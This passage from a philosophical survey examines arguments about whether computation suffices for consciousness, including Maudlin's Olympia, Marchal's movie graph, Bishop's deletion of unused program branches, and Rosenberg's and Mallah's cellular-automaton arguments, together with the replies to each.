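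On Barnes's condition, Olympia does not run the program even though the whole machine table is true of it. Neither the arm alone nor the complete machine then has a toothache, and the contradiction disappears. But this concedes a good deal to Maudlin, who also concluded that a machine table leaves out something important. He suggested that the missing element might be the pattern of causal processes. Unlike Maudlin, Barnes would call this richer notion computation. Klein, in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), similarly classes Olympia with Turing's "O-machines", which can use answers they have not computed, and concludes that it does not undermine claims about ordinary Turing machines.

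Barnes's condition also doesn't settle whether unused parts matter in machines whose input does cause their activity. Klara itself must contain gears that do not turn on the toothache run. Jamming one would change the program without changing anything that happens on that run. If this change doesn't matter to the toothache, then the unused entries in Klara's table weren't needed for it.

In a 2009 exchange with Bruno Marchal, Jesse Mazer suggested defining causal structure by what actually happens, without counterfactuals. He would list the facts about a system's history, such as "cell 71 is black at step 107" for a cellular automaton, and ask which of them follow from which others, given the system's laws. Two systems share a causal structure if one can match up their facts so that the same inferences hold. Mazer thought that even Olympia's arm might have a complicated structure on this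 definition, because the pipes let the filling of one trough affect another that the arm reaches much later.

The pipes give Olympia some structure that a film lacks, but only half of what Klara's memory provides. The contents of a trough in Klara affect which state comes next, whereas in Olympia the water arrives through the pipe and the arm then does what its rods and barriers would have made it do anyway. Whether the pipes are enough depends on whether a memory that nothing reads can contribute to an experience.

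Hardcastle's reply in *Conscious Computations* starts from a machine that multiplies numbers represented by the water levels in tanks, with an empty tank for zero. In her example, one of the two numbers it receives is always zero, so its hose apparatus only ever knocks out stoppers and leaves tanks empty. To be multiplying rather than just producing zero, the machine needs extra tanks and floats that would handle other numbers, but these never do anything. Hardcastle says that if Maudlin's argument worked, it would also show that there can be no computational theory of multiplication, which nobody believes.

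Hardcastle thinks Maudlin has confused an algorithm with the particular computations that a machine carries out. Multiplying two numbers on one occasion depends only on what happens then, but running a multiplication program also depends on what the machine would do with other numbers. Similarly, Hardcastle holds that having a particular conscious state depends only on present activity, while being a conscious system requires the ability to have other states in response to other inputs.

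It follows that Olympia's arm has the toothache even when nothing else is connected to it. Hardcastle accepts this but doesn't consider the arm a conscious system. In Hardcastle's example, the wind briefly blows a heap of leaves into a configuration that mimics somebody's brain state on waking up. The leaves would have the experience for that moment, but one wouldn't call them conscious, because they are only leaves again a moment later.

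This avoids the contradiction by rejecting the third premise, but it also gives up much of computationalism. If the arm has the toothache without running the program, the toothache does not depend on the program. Hardcastle says that having a conscious state just is exhibiting the appropriate pair of input and output, which is close to the behaviourism that Maudlin set aside at the start. This view also brings back the problem of Putnam's rock.

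The comparison with multiplication doesn't do much damage to Maudlin either. He agrees that whether a machine is running a program can depend on its idle parts. He denies only that whether something hurts can depend on them, and multiplication doesn't hurt. (Hardcastle also remarks in a note that the hose does respond to input, because it treats a tank with a stopper differently from a shielded one. But Maudlin's rods and barriers are fittings that the builder installed for one run. The input is the water.)

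### Marchal's film

Bruno Marchal, who worked on logic and artificial intelligence in Brussels, presented a related argument in French at Toulouse in 1988, a year before Maudlin's paper appeared. The two arguments are independent. Marchal's is usually called the movie graph argument, where "graph" has its mathematical meaning of a network.

In *MGA 2*, Marchal (2008) describes Alice, who has an artificial brain made of logic gates. Alice is asleep and dreams of talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom. A dream is convenient because a dreaming brain has almost no inputs or outputs. The positions of the gates don't affect the computation, so engineers can spread them out on a plane. The engineers can also use light instead of electricity. Alice's brain then becomes a flat network of optical gates between two sheets of glass. A liquid crystal fills the gaps, and whenever light falls along the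 line between two gates, the crystal sends a laser beam from one to the other. The engineers save the dream's starting state so that they can repeat the dream exactly, and they film the network while Alice dreams.

Later the gates begin to fail. The engineers project the film onto the network, at the right size and speed, so that its light sets off the beams that the broken gates should have set off. Marchal had already imagined stray particles from a distant cosmic explosion doing this by an extremely unlikely coincidence, but the film does it reliably. A working gate responds to a beam in the same way wherever the beam came from, so everything downstream goes on as before. If experience supervenes on activity, Alice should go on dreaming when one gate has failed, when half of them have, and when all of them have and only a film of a brain remains, projected onto a sheet of glass.

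Marchal (2008), in *MGA 3*, argues that the dream can't depend on the film either. He relies on the principle that one can remove whatever a process doesn't use. For example, someone who only ever uses 990 of his computer's thousand processors can throw away the other ten. Marchal argues that if someone cuts a hole in the screen, whatever passes through the hole is the same as before, so the hole can replace the part of the network that used to be there. The hole can grow until no screen is left. He says the same about holes in the film itself and ends up with an empty projector, which raises the question of whether Alice is still dreaming.

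Marchal also offers an argument he thinks may be simpler. On an imaginary planet, people watch films from trains. The frames stand beside the track, each with a lamp behind it, and the train passes them at 24 frames per second. Nobody needs to watch the film for Alice to dream, so the train can be empty. The train can then be removed, and so can the lamps. This leaves a row of motionless pictures in a field, and Marchal thinks it absurd that a dream should supervene on the activity of something that has no activity.

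Marchal concludes that computationalism is incompatible with supervenience on physical activity. Maudlin had given up computationalism to save supervenience, but Marchal gives up supervenience and keeps computationalism, which he usually calls mechanism. He attaches Alice's dream to the computation itself, considered as a mathematical object, rather than to any physical activity. On his view, a brain only makes the experience more likely to appear in a given history. In the English draft of the introduction to his thesis, *Computation, Physis and Cognition*, he claims that if mechanism is true, then materialism is false and physics must be derived from psychology, which is a branch of number theory.

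The arguments also differ in how they use counterfactuals. Maudlin's arm fails to compute because it would have done the same on any tape. Marchal says he doesn't need this point. His film fails to compute because its frames record successive states without producing one another, so it is only a description of a computation. He even thinks it is a mistake to object that the film lacks counterfactual sensitivity, because one could add that in Maudlin's way, with a spare brain on standby at every frame.

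In a footnote, Maudlin discusses a similar case from Arnold Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain", in which someone cuts all the connections between a brain's neurons and gives each neuron a cartridge that stimulates it at the right moments. Maudlin says that this poses no problem for computationalists, who can deny that the neurons still run the program. Before the connections were cut, if one neuron had not fired, the next would not have fired either, but with the cartridges it would fire anyway. Computationalists can say the same about Marchal's broken gates, but they must then explain, as with Olympia, why losing this dependence should end the dream.

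The later steps of Marchal's argument look weaker than the earlier ones. If consciousness supervenes on activity, the dream continues as long as the activity stays the same. Projecting the film onto broken gates keeps the network's activity roughly the same, though a broken gate presumably does less than a working one. Taking the film out of the projector changes the activity, because the light no longer falls in the pattern of Alice's brain. This differs from removing unused processors, which leaves the other 990 working as they did. Similarly, a row of unlit pictures in a field does nothing like what the glass plate did. A materialist can therefore accept that the projected film produces Alice's dream, since the projector is as physical as any brain, and reject the later steps. That is a bad result for computationalism, because the film computes nothing, but it doesn't support the idea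 that physical activity is irrelevant.

In the discussion that followed Marchal's message, Kory Heath restated the problem in the Game of Life. A computer fills a huge grid with a starting pattern and applies Conway's rule until creatures on the grid move about, talk and have experiences. It also stores every cell's state at every step. On a second run, it only copies the stored patterns back onto the grid. Heath thought a computationalist could hardly claim that the copying produced experiences. On a third run, it applies the rule to half of the cells and copies the other half from the store, like the hybrids between the blinker and its film. Heath asked whether a creature whose brain was divided this way would be conscious.

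Brent Meeker answered that the difference was irrelevant, because even on the first run one cell in a computer's memory doesn't physically act on the next. The processor makes all the changes, so in his view it shouldn't matter whether it uses logic gates or a table. But on the first run the processor reads the neighbouring cells before it changes anything, so they indirectly affect the result, whereas they have no effect when it copies from the store. A grid of physical cells that act directly on their neighbours would avoid this complication. A thought experiment from 2013 uses such a grid, with a recording projected onto it.

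### Other branches of the universe

In *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, Standish (2018) gives a very small example of what both arguments depend on. One program combines two registers with the instruction "or", and another combines them with "and". If both registers hold the same value, the two programs leave the machine in the same state, but they would have left it in different states if the values had differed. Someone who thinks that experience supervenes on physical activity has to treat these two runs alike. Computationalism requires the experience to be the same only if the programs would also agree on other values, and leaves open whether it is the same when they agree by coincidence.

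Standish doubts that Marchal's film raises the problem it is supposed to raise, because somebody had to make the film, and it would have been different if Alice's dream had been different. Standish suggests that the experience belongs only to the original run, and that replaying the film doesn't produce the experience again at a new time and place. But this suggestion already rejects supervenience on activity, because two identical stretches of activity could differ in experience if they had different histories.

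Standish's main proposal uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. If this is right, the events that would activate Olympia's idle parts do happen in some branches. The tape is different in some, and even a machine without inputs will go wrong in some through error or noise. In those branches the floats move and the copies of Klara start up, so one can no longer say that the copies are inert.

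The reply restores a connection between experience and activity. Olympia does the same thing in this branch whether the chains are sound or rusted, but the rusted chains snap in some other branches, so the activity across all the branches differs. A computationalist could say that a toothache supervenes on activity in the whole multiverse. But a toothache at 12:05 would then depend on clockwork turning in other branches, which in the ordinary version of the interpretation have no noticeable effect on this one after they separate. Maudlin found it incredible that a piece of metal that touched nothing could affect a toothache, and the same objection applies to a copy of Klara in another branch.

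Standish points to a different drawback, involving what Marchal calls the universal dovetailer, a program that runs every possible program. It carries out the first step of the first program, then the first step of the second and the second step of the first, and continues this way, starting new programs as it goes. If computationalism is true, a dovetailer that ran for long enough would produce every possible experience. It would make no difference what the dovetailer ran on. Standish's example is an infinitely patient child moving pebbles around by the rules of the Game of Life. The inhabitants of the simulated worlds could never discover the pebbles, because what they observed would depend only on the programs.

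Marchal calls a universe robust if it is big enough to run this much of the dovetailer. Standish argues that a quantum multiverse is robust because every possible human experience occurs somewhere in it. But Marchal reasons that in a robust universe, the underlying matter explains nothing about what anybody observes, and physics follows from the mathematics of computation. So a materialist who uses many worlds to answer Maudlin still arrives at Marchal's conclusion. Standish says that those who reject the multiverse have to give up either physical supervenience or the claim that a copy of a conscious program would be conscious.

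Standish also suggests an approach that doesn't depend on other universes, on which a computation may be conscious only if it receives inputs from an environment that is not itself computational. Dreams would not be exceptions, because a sleeping brain is full of random noise. On this proposal, a digital Alice who repeats a saved dream exactly isn't dreaming, and an undisturbed Game of Life grid has no experiences, however large it is and whatever brain it emulates. Supplying the grid with random inputs would not solve this, because a builder with a record of one run's inputs can make an Olympia for that run too, with an arm that repeats the run and copies of Klara ready for any other inputs.

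## Bishop's step-by-step deletion and its critics, 2002 to 2006

Maudlin built Olympia by adding idle machinery to a device too simple to compute anything. Mark Bishop, then at the University of Reading, does the reverse in "Counterfactuals cannot count" (2002). He imagines a robot that runs a complete program, then removes the parts of the program that the robot isn't using, one after another, until it can go through only one sequence of states. Bishop is replying to Chalmers, and he uses one of Chalmers's own arguments against him.

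### Turing's wheel

Bishop begins with the three-position wheel and its brake, which Turing (1950) introduced as an example of a machine that jumps from one definite state to another. Bishop writes out its table:

```
 position now             q1    q2    q3
 next, with brake off     q2    q3    q1
 next, with brake on      q1    q2    q3
```

Digital computers belong to the same class. Turing estimated that the one then working at Manchester had about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, while the wheel has three.

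In a diagram of the wheel, two arrows leave each position, one for each setting of the brake. Bishop points out that specifying the input leaves only one arrow to follow at each step. A wheel that starts at q1 goes through q1, q2, q3, q1, q2, q3, q1 if the brake stays off, and remains at q1 if the brake stays on. The setting can also change during the run, provided that the specification includes the changes. Six steps allow 64 sequences of brake settings, so the wheel has 192 possible runs from its three starting positions. Specifying the settings leaves three of these runs, one for each starting position. Bishop says that the branching table is then reduced to a single sequence of positions from any one start, and that the wheel functions like clockwork.

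Putnam's labelling method can match a counter's states to any such line. Bishop therefore claims only that, over a limited period, every ordinary object goes through the states that a given program goes through on a given input. This is weaker than Putnam's claim that every ordinary object implements every automaton. If a robot has experiences because its computer goes through certain states, a rock that goes through the same states should have those experiences too. The same would hold for every other ordinary object, a result that Bishop describes in *Dancing with Pixies*, also from 2002, as little pixies dancing everywhere.

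Douglas Hofstadter had objected that one can only make such labellings after the program has run, and that this isn't science. Bishop answers that if one runs the robot again on the same input, it will go through the same states, so this time the labels exist beforehand. No computationalist would say that the robot lost its experiences because somebody could now predict its input.

This answers the complaint about timing but leaves a larger gap. The line describes only one run of the wheel. Even if we know that nobody will use the brake, the wheel could still have stopped, whereas the counter could not. Peter Fletcher, of the University of Keele, put a similar objection to Bishop, using an automaton that recognises which strings of symbols belong to a simple language. He argued that an object that goes through the right states for one string has not thereby recognised it, because recognition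 also depends on what would have happened with other strings. Bishop replies that this confuses recognising a string with having an experience. He allows that recognition may depend on the other strings but denies that experience does. This denial needs a separate argument, which he adapts from Chalmers.

### Joe at the basketball game

Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences. He uses "functional organisation" to mean the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts, whatever they are made of. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

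Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon copy of a person has the person's organisation but no experience. Replacing the person's neurons with silicon chips one at a time, as in the argument Maudlin discussed, would turn the person into the copy. The experience would have to disappear somewhere along the series.

If consciousness disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron with a chip could eliminate a whole field of experience. Someone could then switch that experience on and off by swapping the neuron and the chip back and forth. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, because the fundamental laws of nature contain no other jumps of this kind.

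The other possibility is that the experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise, just as the original person would, but he sees only a tepid pink and hears a distant rumble. He reasons as well as anybody, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing and can't find out. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that the experience never faded, in which case the silicon copy has it too.

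Chalmers allows that experience could come in degrees, but he objects to what the middle of this series would be like. His objection therefore differs from the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to make the difference between a heap and no heap. Chalmers's objection depends on Joe's functioning staying normal. Experience does fade when people fall asleep, but their functioning changes too, and a drowsy person doesn't believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences. Chalmers treats people who are blind and deny it in the same way, because their ability to form beliefs is impaired, unlike Joe's.

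### From R1 to R2

Bishop's first robot, R1, runs a program with the same fine-grained organisation as a system known to be conscious. It repeatedly reports the colour of a red square that stays in front of its camera. The second robot, R2, goes through the same states but can't enter any others. If experience requires counterfactual sensitivity, R1 experiences red but R2 experiences nothing.

Bishop then turns R1 into R2 by deleting, at each branch in the program, a sequence of states that the robot doesn't enter. An instruction such as "if the camera shows red, go to A, otherwise go to B" becomes "go to A". He repeats this until only one path is left. The square stays where it is, and every robot in the series gives the same report.

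If R2 sees nothing, the red experience must either vanish at one deletion or fade over several. But the robots before and after each change differ only by a sequence of states that neither entered. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting those states could dim or remove an experience. In his view, this would require a non-physical interaction between the robot's experience and instructions that its computer never executes, which he calls a form of dualism. He concludes that R2 sees the same bright red as R1.

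Mogensen's recent reply to Chalmers, in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, would not obviously work against Bishop. It assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious neural activity has a particular kind of holistic structure. Vague boundaries might explain why nobody can say which deletion ends the robot's consciousness. But if the deletions don't change the robot's activity, they don't change any holistic structure in that activity either.

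A single deletion can be a much larger step than replacing a neuron. Suppose a program makes twenty yes-or-no tests in a row and its paths never rejoin, so that it has 2²⁰ possible paths, or just over a million. Deleting the unused side of the first test removes half of them, and twenty deletions leave only one. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the ability to take the unused paths might well expect a single deletion of that size to matter. Bishop could reply by deleting the unused entries one at a time, which would make each step very small.

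### A camera stuck on red

Bishop reports an objection from Chalmers, who discussed Bishop's argument with him at a conference in 2001. The objection is that every system between the person and the silicon copy responds to its surroundings as the person would, whereas R2 merely acts like a clockwork toy. The two series would then be too different for Bishop to borrow Chalmers's argument.

Bishop answers with a damaged version of R1. The robot's frame store holds a digital copy of the camera's image for the program to read. If the link between the camera and the frame store breaks so that the frame store always holds an image of a red square, R1 will report a red square whatever is in front of it. But its program and the numbers the program reads are the same as before. Bishop infers that R1 still has its red experience, much as a person can hallucinate red. He concludes that the loss of sensitivity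 to input can't be what deprives R2 of experience.

The premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion is weaker than Bishop needs. The break leaves every branch of R1's program in place. If an engineer wrote the image of a green square directly into the frame store, the damaged R1 would report green, and R2 would still report red. Similarly, a brake whose lever has rusted in the "off" position still works if somebody presses it against the wheel by hand. The example shows that a robot can keep its experience after losing contact with the world, but not that it could keep it after also losing its responses to other images.

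### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers answered in two paragraphs on a page of brief responses on his website, a page he stopped updating around 2005. He says it isn't at all obvious how the gradual transition would work in a combinatorial-state automaton, but he grants that something like it is possible. His main objection is that deletion would plausibly destroy the robot's cognitive states, such as its beliefs, little by little. The fading-qualia argument relies on those states staying the same, so it doesn't apply to Bishop's series.

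This seems right about the argument that Bishop borrowed. If R1 believes that the square is red, it would say no when asked whether the square is green, and it could pick out a red card to match it. As Bishop deletes the branches that handle such requests, there is less and less reason to say that the robot believes anything about the square. By the end, its report of bright red is more like a recorded announcement. Joe's case is absurd because he is a rational person who is completely wrong about his own experience. A robot with no beliefs is not wrong about anything, so its experience could fade without the same absurdity.

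Bishop could reply that judging a square to be red happens at a particular time, and that the deletions don't change anything that happens. Chalmers therefore has to say that beliefs consist at least partly in abilities that aren't being used at the time. This is a natural view of beliefs, since people still know their address when they are asleep. But it doesn't explain why losing those abilities should make the experience of red any duller.

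Chalmers says of the stuck frame store that counterfactually sensitive cognitive processes are what matter, and that a system still has them if it is blind or receives a constant signal. He compares an ordinary human, a blind human, and a humanoid system programmed to go through a single series of brain states. He thinks it most plausible that the first two are conscious and the third is not.

The comparison answers the frame-store example, but it gives weaker support to the view that unused abilities matter. People may deny that the preprogrammed humanoid is conscious because they picture something like a film, whose images don't produce one another. They would then be responding to a difference in what actually happens. A test of unused abilities alone would need a humanoid whose brain states still caused one another in the usual way, and intuitions about that case are much less clear.

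Chalmers ends by addressing the worry that consciousness is an intrinsic property and that mere counterfactual sensitivity is the wrong sort of thing to affect it. He concedes that it may be hard at first to see how counterfactual sensitivity could affect consciousness, but says it is hard to see how any physical property can. He takes the connection between physical properties and consciousness to be contingent, meaning that it could have been otherwise. Given that, he doesn't find it especially hard to accept that some of the relevant physical properties are dispositional (concerning what a thing would do, as fragility does) rather than categorical (concerning how the thing is in itself).

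This answers the charge that dispositions are excluded in principle, but it gives little reason to favour them. It is also hard to see how the colour of a robot's casing could affect its experience, and nobody concludes from this that the colour is a serious candidate. Chalmers's positive reason is that dispositions fit our intuitive judgements about which systems are conscious, so his argument depends heavily on the humanoid example.

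The point about beliefs also doesn't answer Bishop's other reason for thinking that R1 and R2 feel the same, which is that the deleted states played no part in what happened. In *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain* (2009), Bishop says this reasoning follows from Maudlin's thesis that experience supervenes on activity. Bartlett likewise treats Maudlin and Bishop as raising the same conflict between that thesis and the counterfactual requirement. If the deletions leave the robot's activity unchanged, Maudlin's thesis implies that R2 sees red, regardless of what happens to its beliefs.

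### Chrisley's reply

Ron Chrisley disputed this in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), a talk at a consciousness conference in Tucson that April. He describes Bishop's case as a dilemma. If computation is defined loosely, what a system computes depends on the observer. Bishop's example is a circuit that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. It computes "and" if 5 volts stands for true, but "or" if 0 volts does. A stricter, causal definition avoids this problem but refers to states that never occur. Bishop says two systems could then differ only in something non-physical and yet have different experiences.

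Chrisley accepts the stricter notion and denies that it is non-physical. He calls counterfactual properties "the lifeblood of normal, physical, causal explanation". For example, saying that the turnstile is locked means that it would resist a push, and this is a physical fact about the turnstile even when nobody pushes it.

He also argues that systems with different counterfactual properties must differ in some of their actual properties. This is clearly true of the robots, because the instructions that Bishop deletes are stored in R1's memory, perhaps as a pattern of electric charges, and deleting them changes the pattern. So Bishop is wrong to call the dependence a form of dualism. But this point does not answer Maudlin's argument, because the piece of metal between Olympia's gears was also an actual physical object, and Maudlin's complaint was that it did nothing.

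Bishop reports that Chrisley had in mind a more specific difference in what the robots do, not only in states they never enter. When R1 reaches the instruction "if the camera shows red, go to A, otherwise go to B", its processor has to test the colour before it goes to A. After the deletion, it goes straight to A without testing the colour.

R1 and R2 differ by more than the missing tests. A program that doubles a number needs no branches, yet it goes through different states when it starts from 3 than when it starts from 4. Removing every branch from R1's program would therefore not reduce the robot to a single sequence of states. Bishop would also have to replace instructions such as "double this number" with ones such as "write 6". By the time R1 had turned into R2, the processor would no longer do most of the computation it once did on the image of the square.

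Chrisley also objects that Bishop's argument would prove too much. If states that a system never enters can't contribute to an explanation, then computational states can't explain anything, including why a computer produces the output it does. This is a good objection to any general principle that what doesn't happen makes no difference. Bishop can avoid it by limiting the principle to experience, as he did when he told Fletcher that recognising a string might depend on other strings. He then has to say why experience should be the exception. Maudlin's answer was that a toothache happens at a particular time and so should depend on what is happening then.

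Chrisley suggests how unused states could matter even to a momentary experience. On Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's sensorimotor theory, perceiving something involves a grasp of how one's sensations would change if one moved. Part of seeing a square might be expecting its image to shift left when one's eyes turn right. Chrisley understands such an expectation as a disposition to produce the computational state that corresponds to the sensation one would have. If that is correct, R1 might lose part of its experience of the square when Bishop deletes the branch for turning the camera, even though the camera never turns. Deleting a branch for playing chess would presumably make no difference to that experience. The suggestion depends on the sensorimotor theory, but it offers a reason why some unused branches would matter and others would not.

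It also has a consequence for brain research, which Chrisley accepts. If computationalism is true, scientists looking for the physical correlates of an experience will fail if they consider only the brain's activity at the time and ignore its dispositions. Maudlin had used an example of two identical recordings of a brain to describe nearly the same consequence, which he considered a reason to reject computationalism.

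### Bishop's answer about compilers

Bishop tried to show that the missing tests don't matter. A compiler translates a programmer's instructions into ones the processor can execute, and many compilers remove steps they detect as unnecessary. If a program contains the test "if 11 is greater than 10, go to A, otherwise go to B", such a compiler replaces it with "go to A". Bishop says that executing the test can't have any special effect on experience, because otherwise a robot's experience would depend on which compiler its builder had used.

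Bishop then describes four robots, each with a red card in front of its sensor and all with the same program. Robot A works normally. A red light shines permanently on robot B's sensor. Robot C's sensor is faulty and always registers red. In robot D, the circuit that stores the reading holds the value for red whatever the sensor registers. The program does the same thing in all four, so if experience supervenes on activity, they all see red. But an optimising compiler could remove the colour test from robot D's program, because the test can have only one result. Bishop concludes that the unused branch can be removed too.

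It is easy to agree about one redundant test, but the same reasoning extends to the whole program. A compiler given every input in advance could compute the entire run and leave a program that only printed a list of answers. Hardly any computationalist would expect that program to see red, because the compiler has already done all the computing. Experience would then depend on the compiler after all, and a computationalist can accept this, since the two compilers would have left the robot very different computations to perform.

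Bishop could avoid Chrisley's objection more simply by leaving the tests alone. Suppose he kept the instruction "if the camera shows red, go to A, otherwise go to B" and erased only the instructions stored at B. While the robot looked at the red square, its processor would make the same tests and calculations as before. The only difference would be that some memory the processor never read was now blank. Bishop could do this to every branch the robot doesn't enter. If the robot were then shown green instead of red, it would crash, just as a push would have broken the turnstile's cracked bolt.

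Anyone who accepts supervenience on activity has to say that this robot sees red exactly as R1 does, although by Chalmers's definition it no longer implements R1's program. This is a serious difficulty for computationalists who require full counterfactual sensitivity, and neither Chalmers's point about beliefs nor Chrisley's about missing tests removes it. But the robot still differs greatly from a rock. Its processor compares and adds the numbers in its memory, and the results determine what it does next, whereas a counter's readings have the right labels only because somebody assigned them. To extend his argument from the robot to the counter, Bishop has to assume that only the order of the states matters, and the deletions give no reason to believe that.

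## Two early arguments from cellular automata: Rosenberg and Mallah

Bishop asked whether removing a robot's unused responses could take away its experience. Gregg Rosenberg argued that even a system with all its responses intact need not have any experience. He used the Game of Life to make this argument in his 1997 dissertation, *A Place for Consciousness*, and developed it in a 2004 book of the same name. In 2007 the physicist Jacques Mallah also used a cellular automaton, but to defend computationalism. He argued that what a system computes depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances, because its activity alone doesn't determine the computation.

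### A world made only of cells

Rosenberg argues against physicalism, which he defines in the book's chapter *The Argument against Physicalism* as the view that the fundamental physical facts are the only fundamental facts. If this is right, the facts about tables, economies and pains must all follow from the physical ones. To find out what kinds of fact could follow, he imagines a universe with much simpler physics, which he calls a pure Life world. It consists only of an infinite Game of Life grid. "On" and "off" are its basic physical properties, and Conway's rules are its laws. It has no other fundamental facts, so there is no computer running the grid and there are no lamps making up its cells.

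A great deal about a Life world follows from the facts about its cells. Someone who knew which cells were on at each step, and knew what a glider was, could work out where all the gliders were. One can't define a glider in terms of Conway's cells, because other cellular automata have gliders too, but a Life world can still provide everything a glider requires. The Game of Life can also support patterns that copy themselves, so Rosenberg allows that a pure Life world might contain living things, perhaps with ecologies and even economies.

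Rosenberg denies that a world whose physics was the Game of Life would have to contain any experience, however complicated its patterns became. Its physics specifies only that "on" and "off" are different and how cells change from one to the other. All we can say about "on" is that it isn't "off" and that it obeys certain rules. Rosenberg calls this a bare difference. We could swap the two words and rewrite the rules to match, so that a cell is off at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are off, unchanged if exactly two are, and otherwise on. The new description would fit the same world, because the cells have no other properties that could conflict with it.

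Rosenberg thinks experiences are different because they have qualities. Red differs from green, but there is also something that red is like. He counts this as an observation. He recalls thinking about his childhood while scouring a bathtub, and says he knew what he was thinking about from the images and remembered emotions that accompanied the thought. He argues that if the fact that he had the thought is observable, his evidence for it must be observable too. He concludes that the facts about a pure Life world do not entail any experience, since no arrangement of bare differences constitutes a quality.

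Rosenberg supports this last claim with an example about coloured dots. Tightly packed red and yellow dots can look orange. He says that yellow and green are as far apart in hue as red and yellow, yet yellow and green dots don't look orange. So it matters which colours they are, as well as how much they differ. But he compares only the distance between the colours in each pair. The pairs might still differ in how they relate to the other colours, and a physicalist could say that being orange is just having a certain place in the whole pattern of relations. Rosenberg would reply that something must fill the places, but the example was supposed to support that claim.

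The argument applies to real physics if real physics also specifies only bare differences, and Rosenberg thinks it does. Physicists distinguish mass, charge and spin and state the laws that each obeys, much as Conway did for on and off. The real laws are far more complicated, and they govern particles and fields instead of squares, but Rosenberg doesn't see how either difference could help produce a quality.

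Some philosophers object that real things have an inner nature that physics doesn't describe, and that this nature might be responsible for experience. Rosenberg is sympathetic to the idea but denies that it saves physicalism. He imagines waking up in a universe where every particle had swapped inner natures with its antiparticle, while the laws stayed the same. No experiment could detect the change, so he considers such natures to be facts beyond the physical ones.

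### Whether counterfactual facts would help

Rosenberg does account for what the cells would have done in other circumstances, which a computationalist might suspect he left out. Conway's rules cover every combination of neighbours, including those that never occur, and in his dissertation Rosenberg defines the ancestors of a cell's state as the earlier states that would have changed it if they had been different.

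Rosenberg also asks whether counterfactual facts could supply the missing quality, and concludes that they are the wrong kind of thing. On the usual accounts, a claim about what a cell would have done describes another possible world in which things went differently. He doesn't see how a pattern of bare differences in this world could acquire a feeling because a similar pattern exists in another.

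Adding or removing counterfactual facts would therefore not change his verdict. Activity in a pure Life world is only cells turning on and off, so it doesn't entail experience either. The argument therefore doesn't help Maudlin show that experience depends on activity alone.

Rosenberg's argument also does not refute computationalism. He distinguishes between what the physical facts logically entail and what follows from them by a further law of nature. A computationalist could hold that such a law gives an experience to anything that performs the right computation. A pure Life world would then lack experience because it has no such law, while a grid of lamps in our world might have experience. Chalmers regards the connection between physical properties and consciousness as contingent, so he could accept the argument and remain a computationalist. In a separate argument, Rosenberg doubts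 that a fundamental law would refer to anything as complicated as a system's functions.

### Entailments that nobody could foresee

Physicalists often reply that one fact can guarantee another even if nobody could have worked this out in advance. Nobody could have learned that water is H₂O just by thinking about the word "water", yet on a widely held view nothing could be water without being H₂O. The philosopher Joseph Levine therefore suggested that the gap between brain processes and experience might exist only in our understanding. Similarly, a pattern of cells might guarantee a toothache even though nobody could deduce the toothache from the pattern.

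Rosenberg answers that water is a different case, because chemists can derive its behavior from facts about H₂O and identify the two for that reason, though they could not have known in advance which substance the word "water" refers to. No similar derivation leads from brain processes to experience. Rosenberg says that if some hidden feature of the brain makes experience unavoidable, and no physical theory could include it, the feature isn't physical.

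This is a good answer to anyone who appeals to hidden features, since a pure Life world has none by definition. It is less effective against physicalists who say that a pain is a brain process, which people can think about either by feeling it or by studying it. On their view, nothing is hidden, and the deduction fails only because the two ways of thinking are so different. The same could be true of a pattern in a Life world. Rosenberg objects that such an identity would be unlike any other in science. That seems right, but these physicalists can accept it, since nothing else in science involves feeling the thing one is studying.

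Robert Kirk argued in 1994 that the functional facts do entail experience. He too imagines replacing someone's neurons. Kirk thinks that if the replacement changed the person's experience, the person would be aware of the change. But since the new neurons do everything the old ones did, the person couldn't mention it or even look puzzled. He finds such awareness incoherent, and infers that experience follows from functional organisation, which follows from the physical facts. If so, a Life pattern organised like a human brain would have to be conscious.

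Rosenberg grants that Kirk may be right to connect experience with functional organisation. But he replies that the physical facts don't settle a system's functional organisation, because that organisation depends on causation, and physics leaves out some aspects of causation. He acknowledges that his theory of causation seems very radical when stated baldly, so the reply will not persuade many physicalists by itself. He also suggests that Kirk's argument might establish only that experience and organisation go together by a law of nature.

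A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* accepted that the Life world might lack red but denied that the physical world does. The reviewer held that red is a property of external objects and that physicists can measure and explain it. This reply works better for colours than for sensations such as toothaches. Rosenberg could also say that physicists describe a red surface only by its effects on light and measuring instruments, which would make red another bare difference.

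### Mallah's heap of switches

In Rosenberg's world, it is a basic fact which cells are neighbours. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, describes a cellular automaton in which nobody can see which cells are neighbours. Most of the paper is about physics, but Mallah needed a definition of implementation for it and defends that definition against Maudlin.

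Like Chalmers, he requires the transitions to hold for every state that the labelling covers. He illustrates why with a digital clock that counts from 0 to 7 and then starts again. The clock does not satisfy every possible table, even though it eventually gets from any number to any other. Suppose a table requires 2 to lead to 5 and 4 to lead to 1. If the clock shows 2 now, it will show 5 three ticks later, as required. But if it had shown 4 instead, it would have shown 7 three ticks later, not 1, so it does not satisfy the table.

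Mallah then imagines a heap of electronic switches, each acting as one cell of an automaton. They lie in no particular order, connected by a tangle of wires, and extra wires carry unrelated signals. Someone who watched only the switches would learn little about the automaton, because they couldn't tell which switches were neighbours, but they could reconstruct the grid by tracing which switches affected which. Mallah next imagines switches that act at random and happen to behave like the wired ones for a while. He says these surely don't implement the automaton, and concludes that we must reject the "activity hypothesis", his name for Maudlin's view that consciousness depends only on physical activity.

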